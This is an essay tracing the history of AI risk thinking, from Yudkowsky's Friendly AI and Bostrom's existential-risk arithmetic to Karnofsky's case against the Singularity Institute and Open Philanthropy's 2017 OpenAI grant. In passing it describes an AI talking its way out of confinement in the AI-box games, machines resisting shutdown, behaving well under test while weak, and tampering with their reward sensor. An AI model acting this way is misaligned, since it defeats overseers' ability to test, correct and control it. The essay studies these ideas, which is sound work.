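In the late 1990s Yudkowsky had thought that a superintelligence would behave well of its own accord. He reasoned that if some things really are valuable, a superintelligence would find out what they are better than we can, and would pursue them. If nothing is valuable, its actions could not destroy anything of value. He concluded that we could not lose anything of value by building one.

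Both parts of this argument fail. Working out what is right doesn't make a mind care about it, just as a chess program that stored a perfect moral treatise would still play to win. And people who doubt that objective values exist still have plenty to lose, since a parent convinced by a book of moral scepticism still wants their children to live.

Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. By June 2001 he thought that engineers would have to design benevolence into an AI. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features needed for a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and analysed how its psychology would differ from ours. In late 2002, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that they could have killed everybody if anyone had managed to build them.

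He now pictured a mind as a machine. It takes in information through its senses, uses a model to predict the outcome of each possible action, and ranks those outcomes with a utility function. It then takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. If an engineer gave it a different ranking, the same machine would steer the world toward a different outcome just as competently. Improving the model makes the machine more powerful but does not improve the ranking, and most possible rankings give no weight to people.

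Friendliness in this sense, which is different from politeness or obedience, has to survive while the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a mind that wanted people to flourish would refuse any change that would make it stop wanting that, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made them enjoy killing. But a machine with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal for the same reason, so he came to think that the designers had to get the goal right the first time.

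In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligent machine, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. This would avoid letting a few programmers' moral opinions determine the future, but it is far from clear that people's improved wishes would agree on much, and nobody knew how to program any of it.

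Yudkowsky also wanted to show that locking the machine up wouldn't work, as Vinge had argued in 1993. In March 2002 he played the part of a confined AI in a text conversation with a volunteer whose job was to keep it confined, and talked his way out. He did it again with another volunteer that July and with a third in 2005, though he later reported losing two further games. He has never published the transcripts, so we know only that some people who had expected to hold firm gave in.

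The Singularity Institute's official purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky did. Timelines traces the change through the Institute's tax forms, which until 2006 gave its purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. The Institute added the words "safe" and "stable" in 2007, and in 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By then, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2011 the Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI.

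The Institute kept appealing to donors after its aim changed from bringing the Singularity sooner, as in 2002, to making it survivable. The *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraiser in the winter of 2010–11, invited people interested in "optimal philanthropy" to give to the Institute.

### Existential risk

Nick Bostrom reached a similar position through moral philosophy, without needing a theory of how AI would work. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined its subject as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four kinds:

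- A bang is a sudden extinction.
- In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some kind of posthuman world arises, but only a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible, such as one that serves a single flawed machine.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

Three of the four items on the list refer to posthumanity. By this scheme, a contented world whose people had permanently lost the chance to change would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Max More would agree, but most people wouldn't. The word "potential" in the definition is vaguer than the list and lets each reader decide what humanity might become. I suspect that no movement of people with ordinary hopes for their grandchildren would have adopted the list, but many could adopt the definition.

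Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He also argued that humanity can't handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

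He still wanted superintelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* traces the best-known image of AI risk, a machine that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense, to another paper he published in 2003. In that paper, Gleiberman notes, he also expected that superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering. He even agreed with the young Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could then protect us from nanotechnology, whereas in the opposite order we would have to survive both.

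### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) asks what we lose by settling space later than we could. He estimated the loss as follows:

1. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars.
2. With very advanced technology, computers powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38.
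4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. That is about 10^29 lives a second.

Dividing by the number of seconds in a century actually gives about 3 × 10^28, but the rounding doesn't affect the argument. For readers who doubt that a computer can be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives about a hundred trillion (10^14) lives a second.

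Bostrom argued that donors should not make speed their priority, because we might never settle space at all. He still saw great value in speed, since by his reasoning a donor who brought space settlement forward by one second would add more lives than there have ever been people. "Few other philanthropic causes could hope to match that level of utilitarian payoff," he wrote.

A small model shows why. Let *p* be the probability that humanity gets to settle space, *v* the value of each year of settlement, *T* the number of years available if we started now, and *D* the delay in years:

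expected value = p × v × (T − D)

Now suppose that waiting raises *p* by one percentage point. The wait is worthwhile as long as

D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so take *T* as one billion. If the extra point raises *p* from 99% to 100%, we should accept a delay of up to 10 million years. If it raises *p* from 50% to 51%, the limit is nearly 20 million. Bostrom's own figure was that a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Much smaller reductions in risk are still worth a lot of waiting:

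| Reduction in risk | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 year |

The table uses the same billion years and assumes that success is otherwise almost certain. *v* drops out because delay and extinction both destroy the same kind of value, so the trade is the same whether a second is worth 10^29 lives or 10^14. It depends on how long the future could last. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian could replace "maximise expected utility" with the simpler rule "Minimize existential risk!"

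The calculation doesn't show that waiting makes us safer. If every year without superintelligence carries a 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe, ten years of waiting cancels about one percentage point of any reduction in risk it brings, and the millions of years in the table are irrelevant. Yudkowsky had this worry about nanotechnology in 2000. So someone can accept everything in *Astronomical Waste* and still want to hurry, if they think the world is already dangerous enough.

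### The people who would never exist

Bostrom's argument depends on total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. On this theory, creating a happy person adds value, just as making an existing person happier does. The theory is impersonal because it counts people whose existence depends on what we do.

The main objection is that nobody suffers the loss if we settle the supercluster a second late, because the people who would have lived never exist. People who hold a person-affecting view count only the interests of those who already exist. They still have strong reason to prevent extinction, which would kill them and everyone they know, but they weigh safety against speed very differently.

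Gleiberman quotes a 2006 estimate by the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young, or about 36.5 million a year. If superintelligence would end these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 36.5 million more of them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 65 million of the 6.5 billion people then alive. On these figures, that reduction would justify a delay of less than two years, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years.

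Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that people with person-affecting views have more reason to care about speed, and he returned to the question in a 2026 paper. But the philosopher Derek Parfit had shown in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the person-affecting view has a problem. A policy that ruins the climate two centuries from now will also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people alive then would not otherwise have existed, so the policy hasn't made them worse off, yet nearly everyone thinks it is wrong. Parfit also found a problem with the total view, which implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

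Bostrom's numbers are so large that possible people dominate the calculation even if each is given only a little weight. If a possible life counts for a millionth of an actual one, his lower estimate still leaves a loss equivalent to a hundred million actual lives a second, and the concerns of people now alive count for almost nothing. A real compromise has to limit the total weight of possible people, which means no longer simply adding up the value of each life.

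### A transhumanism that wanted government

Bostrom was also trying to make transhumanism respectable. He and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom writes that they wanted a more mature movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. The association was loosely organised until James Hughes became its secretary after a meeting in 2001. By 2005 it had a constitution and roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

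In 2002, Hughes argued that transhumanists should reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments had to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. Otherwise, he warned, the public would side with those who wanted to ban them. Gleiberman calls this a rebranding, and Hughes was certainly thinking about how to win support. But he was also on the left and wanted the state to pay for enhancement, and the Extropians' suspicion of government was an obstacle to that. An organisation that asks the state to make drugs and implants safe can easily ask it to do the same for AI.

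In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers studied human enhancement and the copying of brains into computers alongside existential risk. At the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100. Their median estimates for extinction caused by superintelligent AI and by nanotechnological weapons were both 5%. The poll was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, but it suggests that AI was not yet considered a greater danger than nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's original fear.

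The institute lasted 19 years. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. The episode hurt the institute's reputation, but the freeze was already in place. The institute itself blamed bureaucratic conflict with the faculty.

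### Transhumanists who were not persuaded

Max More thought the cautious side was overlooking the downsides of caution. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle, which he and Vita-More later reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He was responding to the precautionary principle. Under its stronger versions, regulators should block a technology until its makers can show that it is safe. More argued that nobody could have shown this for most of the inventions we now depend on. His principle is that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and that anyone proposing a restriction should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits the restriction would prevent, and keep it in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

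Taken literally, this doesn't rule out strict limits on AI. If Bostrom was right that the chance of an existential disaster is at least 25%, a proportionate response might be very severe. The disagreement is about evidence. In 2004 no machine was close to superintelligence, so there was nothing to test, and More could fairly say that the danger was speculative. Bostrom could answer that the first solid evidence of the danger might be the catastrophe itself. More's demand for evidence works well for drugs, because when a trial goes badly, most people are unharmed and can learn from the result.

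Goertzel's dissent came from inside the Singularity Institute. He was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and the Institute helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. In October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he attacked the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He reconstructed the case for it as four claims:

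1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about us.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something terrible.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a very fast intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine that explodes is provably Friendly, it will probably not respect our right to exist.

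Goertzel replied that people would design and teach the machine rather than pick a mind at random, and he expected this to strongly influence its values. He accepted that human values are complex but saw no good argument that they are fragile. He thought a fast intelligence explosion was possible, but expected people to have time to study less capable systems first. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine Friendly, and thought a useful theory of AI safety would have to come from experiments with early AGI.

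Defenders of the Institute had a good answer to the argument about drift. A machine with vague, shifting goals would eventually be able to build a successor with precise and permanent ones, and would have a reason to. That would make permanent whatever goals the machine had at the time. Goertzel's view of method has held up better. Companies have since built very capable systems without proving anything about them, and researchers learn about alignment largely by experimenting on those systems. It is still unclear whether teaching a machine is enough to make it care about us once it is far more capable than its teachers. Effective altruists gave more weight to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Institute, which came from outside transhumanism, than to Goertzel's.

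The economist Robin Hanson, another regular on the Extropians' list, doubted that any one machine would matter so much. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky from late 2008. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI gradually and to copy and buy one another's advances, as firms do with other technologies. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. If so, the first design settles the future and it makes sense to spend years getting it right, whereas in Hanson's scenario a badly designed machine is one competitor among many.

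Pearce, who had helped Bostrom found the World Transhumanist Association, thought both sides were wrong about where superintelligence would come from. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he had called for the abolition of suffering in humans and other animals, with drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. Bostrom describes the intended result as life on "gradients of bliss", in which people would still feel better or worse but never bad. Pearce later argued in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that the minds to follow ours would be our own descendants. They would edit their genes and use their improved brains to edit them better, a version of Good's loop with generations of humans instead of machines.

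Pearce ruled out digital computers because he thinks they can't be conscious subjects. When you look at a street, you experience one scene, although different groups of neurons handle colour, shape and movement. Pearce argues that a digital computer can't bind its separate operations into a single experience, however fast or well programmed it is. He suspects that brains do this through quantum effects. Most physicists think such effects vanish far too quickly in a warm brain to be of any use, and there is no agreed explanation of how brains bind experience, so his confidence about computers seems premature.

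If Pearce is right, though, Bostrom's 10^29 lives a second would contain no experience, and only his estimate for biological people would still hold. Machines would still be dangerous, since they don't need feelings to turn the solar system into a computer. But if we handed the future over to them, nobody would experience it, however intelligent they seemed.

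## 2007 to 2017: Effective altruists come to fund work on AI risk

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund analysts, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show their work was effective. At the time, the Singularity Institute was asking donors to fund research on a kind of AI that nobody could yet build. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI.

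### Charities that could prove it

GiveWell looked for programmes that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable". It found most of them in global health, where researchers had run randomised trials of, for example, insecticide-treated nets against malaria. Karnofsky put great weight on feedback loops, in which an organisation tries something, sees how it goes, adjusts and tries again. He thought anyone's reasoning was extremely unreliable without them, and that most charities didn't have them.

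Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009 to help people find effective charities and commit to supporting them. As Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts, 80,000 Hours followed two years later to study careers. One of its best-known early suggestions was to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary.

None of this required a view about AI, but the founders knew the people who had one. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. In GiveWell's first year, Karnofsky met Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, who pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. Karnofsky recalled these meetings in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've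 Changed My Mind* (2016). He liked the group's habit of arguing everything out explicitly. But when he tried such arguments on friends, they found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly", and he suspected his taste for them was a weakness.

GiveWell (2010) told readers that the "enormous risks and upsides" of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong place to give. The next year, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any kind of giving. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had just started a foundation, Good Ventures, which became GiveWell's partner. According to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*, the partnership was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

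### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Once GiveWell could consider anything, it could no longer tell people who asked about the Institute that it was outside GiveWell's scope. In 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft. He conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered.

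Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had built a superintelligence, had what it believed was an airtight argument that the machine was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. He thought that if the Institute then switched the machine on, the chance of catastrophe would still exceed 90%. Even cryptographers, who have had decades of practice, sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Muehlhauser replied that the Institute had always said Friendly AI was very hard. He argued that unless there was a safer alternative, Karnofsky had shown only that research on Friendliness would reduce the risk without removing it.

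Karnofsky thought AGI would be safer as a tool than as an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the answer itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that AGI could too, and a tool-AGI might help people work out how to build a safe agent. He thought that by assuming AGI would be an agent, the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous design. He had developed the distinction between tools and agents in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), an exchange with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Institute.

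Yudkowsky answered that a very capable tool would give advice that nobody could check. It might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer. If biologists couldn't verify this, the programmers would want the tool to give explanations that people understand and accept, and it would then be choosing what to say by its effect on people. A LessWrong commenter had imagined asking such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It reports that the patient will soon die whatever happens, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also pointed out that a lot of software already acted without asking, from engine controls to trading programs.

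Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Karnofsky had anticipated this, but doubted that a team reckless enough to release an agent would bother with a theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser was right that teams would have an incentive to build agents. Companies have turned language models, which started out fairly close to Karnofsky's tools, into agents that write and run code, because customers want them to do the work rather than explain how to do it. But the same companies employ alignment researchers, so Karnofsky was too quick to assume that anyone who built agents would ignore alignment.

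Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that it depended on a very specific future. Narrower AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless, and he compared some of the Institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or make no sense. Muehlhauser said the Institute wanted a team of specialists who could tell which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than one fixed theory. He said the basic argument assumed only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what we like, and that research could improve the odds. This position was much easier to defend but also broader, and Karnofsky replied that a broader mission called for a more impressive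 organisation.

He didn't think the Institute was one. It lacked strong endorsements, spent much of its time on things other than research, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He said the Institute had hardly tried to get endorsements, and had concentrated on building a movement because it couldn't yet afford a research team.

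Some supporters said that with so much at stake, even a minuscule chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a thought experiment in which a stranger promises such a vast reward for your wallet that handing it over seems worthwhile, however unlikely the reward. Yudkowsky also rejected the supporters' argument. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money for better organisations, and said GiveWell would investigate the field.

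### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky had relied heavily on two assumptions: that any important subject had people who understood it, and that if computer scientists weren't endorsing the Institute, they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in AI risk, or were afraid of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it.

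He began a brief investigation in January 2014. That month, in a *Conversation on existential risk* with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally and doubted that a sharp line separated those that threaten extinction from the rest. So he was becoming more open to work on AI without accepting Bostrom's view that existential risk should outweigh everything else.

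Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom argued that a machine wouldn't be kind just because it was clever. Whatever its goal, it would usually have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. A machine with bad goals would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests might be poor evidence of what it would do once nobody could stop it. He also warned that, even in a tool with no goals of its own, a powerful enough search for plans could find a disastrous one.

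Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication. He thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though more carefully stated, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it mattered. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. In his view, no academic field had the relevant expertise, and nobody had clearly thought about the problem more than Bostrom and the Institute's staff.

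The technology also counted against his earlier view. In reinforcement learning, programmers train a system by rewarding it for what it achieves, and he now thought this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had expected tools to be transparent, but deep learning made it very hard to see why a system had reached its answer. His reading of history had also made him less suspicious of abstract argument. Jeremy Bentham had used simple logic to reach conclusions that repelled his contemporaries, such as that the law should not punish homosexual acts, and a remarkable number of those conclusions now look right.

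In a summary that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, Karnofsky said he had once seen AI risk as effective altruists' "strange preoccupation" but now saw it as an important issue they had noticed early. His reasoning was sound but incomplete. Learning that experts have no good reply to an argument mainly removes a reason to reject it, and he still needed a reason to accept it. He relied for that on a small group of people, many of them friends, who had already decided that the subject mattered. He knew this, and listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

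### Dylan Matthews at Google

Effective altruists met at Google's campus in Mountain View in the summer of 2015. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews shared the movement's aims but left worried that a movement that had been mostly about global poverty was turning into one that paid for computer science research. He wrote about this in an article that NextBillion reposted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015).

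When Matthews raised poverty, people told him that even an infinitesimal cut in the risk from AI mattered more, because 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces his reply that this logic could defend "just about anything". By the same logic, he argued, you would have to pay a wizard who asked for money to save humanity with a spell. He also objected that people had made up the probabilities. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he thought the movement's ideas increasingly reflected the "class position and interests" of its members, many of them white men in the technology industry.

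Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, replied in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*. He granted that what Matthews had heard was a form of Pascal's Mugging, but serious advocates didn't argue this way. Muehlhauser had said in 2012 that the Institute didn't think the probability of a large impact was tiny, and Karnofsky found that key staff there and at Bostrom's institute usually offered positive reasons for thinking a scenario at least 1% or 10% likely. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that someone who puts dozens of zeroes after the decimal point in a donation's chance of success is claiming enormous certainty, with no better evidence than people who give a higher number.

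The charge about class is harder to dismiss, because people tend to overrate problems that their own skills can solve. GiveWell's demand for measured results had protected well against that, and a grant-maker that relaxed it needed some other way to compare work on AI risk with work on malaria. Still, the charge doesn't show that AI is safe, since programmers might notice a danger in computing before anyone else.

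### Malaria nets and AI in one sum

Effective altruists compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In Open Philanthropy's version, scale goes by the name of importance. 80,000 Hours has expressed the test as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more money would solve.
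- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the money going to the problem.

The numbers below are invented, though those for malaria are roughly realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extremely powerful AI within 20 years, and a 1% chance that such AI, if built, kills everyone. Each of seven billion people then has a 0.1% chance of being killed, which amounts to seven million expected deaths.

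| | Malaria, one year | AI, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: expected deaths | 600,000 | 7 million |
| Money already going to the problem | $3 billion | $200 million |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 0.033% | 0.5% |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more money | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths prevented by the extra $1 million | 200 | 350 |

AI ranks first here even though the table lists it as 100 times less tractable than malaria and includes only people already alive. Someone can therefore prefer AI without accepting longtermism, which makes the stakes much larger still.

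But this result depends heavily on how tractable AI risk is assumed to be. Researchers can estimate the malaria column from trials and death records, whereas nobody has measured how far spending reduces the risk from AI. If AI is 1,000 times less tractable than malaria instead of 100, the extra $1 million prevents only 35 deaths. At a factor of 175, it prevents the same number of deaths in either cause, and it is hard to see what evidence in 2016 could have shown whether the true factor was higher or lower. AI's advantage would also shrink as other donors arrived, because the same $1 million would be a smaller proportional increase in funding.

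In the table, $1 million has a one in 20 million chance of saving everyone. That chance is small, but far larger than those in a Pascal's Mugging. People vote in national elections with a similar chance of deciding the result.

### Hits-based giving

Donors who fund work on AI risk must be willing to support projects that will probably achieve nothing. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky called its approach to such projects "hits-based giving", and wrote that it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, he regarded a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths as no better than one with a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation.

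Karnofsky cited past hits. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that led to the Green Revolution in farming, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Nobody could have produced strong evidence beforehand that either would succeed, so a funder who insisted on such evidence would have missed both. For the same reason, Karnofsky wouldn't always defer to experts, and he wouldn't rule out grants supported mainly by his friends.

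A funder who expects most grants to fail finds it hard to tell whether too many are failing. Suppose ten grants all fail. If each had a 10% chance of success, this happens 35% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, it happens 90% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence against the funder's judgement, even though grants of the second kind do, on average, a tenth as much good per dollar. In December 2016 the effective altruist Peter Wildeford proposed a study of how often such giving works in practice and offered $1,500 towards it (*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford 2016).

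The results of grants to reduce AI risk are particularly hard to judge. It is easy to see when farmers are growing more wheat, but if no AI catastrophe happens, that could be because the grants worked or because there was never much danger.

### The 2016 decision

Karnofsky announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year, and that it would commit more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause. He gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected progress in AI to be good on the whole, but feared that people might misuse very powerful systems, or that such systems might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their programmers hadn't intended. Few organisations were working on these risks, and he knew of no comparably large private funder focused on them now that Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

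His biggest doubt had been about tractability, but it reassured him that researchers could name problems to work on now. For example, a program that learns to play Atari games gets the score as its reward. A more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then try to stop anyone from repairing the sensor, even if it had shown no sign of this in testing. Researchers could look for training methods that avoid this problem before anyone built a system capable of it.

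Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers, particularly likely critics, for their opinions, and 25 talked to it. Most hadn't thought much about the risks but seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined, so the sample probably overstated the field's support. Karnofsky also worried that publicity would provoke regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful at that stage.

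He gave the cause high priority partly because of a forecast about what he called transformative AI, set out in Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The term means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a more detailed definition, he said AI would count if it met any of these conditions:

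- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a change.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of all wages, at a similar cost to employing people.
- It drove such a change directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate that high, but highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. Surveys of researchers gave his view some support, though he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, had compared worrying about evil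 AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Karnofsky's 20 years end in May 2036. As of December 2026, no system clearly meets the definition, but the condition about scientific research looks much closer to being met. AI already does a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic, and even the sceptic Ege Erdil puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years at up to 20%. Karnofsky offered his 10% as a minimum, and it has held up very well as one, though it now looks far too low as a best guess for 2036.

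### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something larger. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other member, would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

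The board seat was the main point of the grant. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. It wanted to be close to such a company, learn from it and encourage it to do alignment research. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

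The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting the endorsement of a leading funder of safety work. That October, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years for the former Singularity Institute, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

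Hits-based funders were supposed to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. The obvious danger was that a stronger OpenAI would speed up the race to build powerful AI, and Open Philanthropy didn't discuss this in its published case for the grant. It is unclear how much difference the money made. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and recalls that Karnofsky got the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of its four remaining members, along with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman.

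## 2017 to 2022: The expected-value case for putting AI first

Karnofsky had justified Open Philanthropy's spending on AI with a rough forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Over the next five years, other effective altruists tried to put numbers on the rest of the argument, including how likely a catastrophe was and how much a donor could do about it.

Many of them relied on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who may ever live would live then. MacAskill and Toby Ord began using the word around 2017. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in "Astronomical Waste", but only for total utilitarians. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher, tried to show that people with many other moral views should accept longtermism too. They defended the strong claim that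 in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those that are near-best for the far future, meaning everything from about 100 years on.

### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People's wellbeing counts equally whenever they live.
2. There may be very many future people.
3. AI could end human civilisation or fix its course permanently.
4. Money spent now can change the odds of that.
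5. So spending on AI risk has a higher expected value than other uses of the money.

The moral premise is that future people count equally. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that "the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens". If we discounted wellbeing by 1% per year, a life lived 1,000 years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the argument would fail. Greaves and MacAskill admit this, but say that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Economists are less united, and only 38% of the specialists in one survey favoured a rate of zero. The philosophers seem right, since it's hard to see why a child's pain would matter less because it happens in the year 3000.

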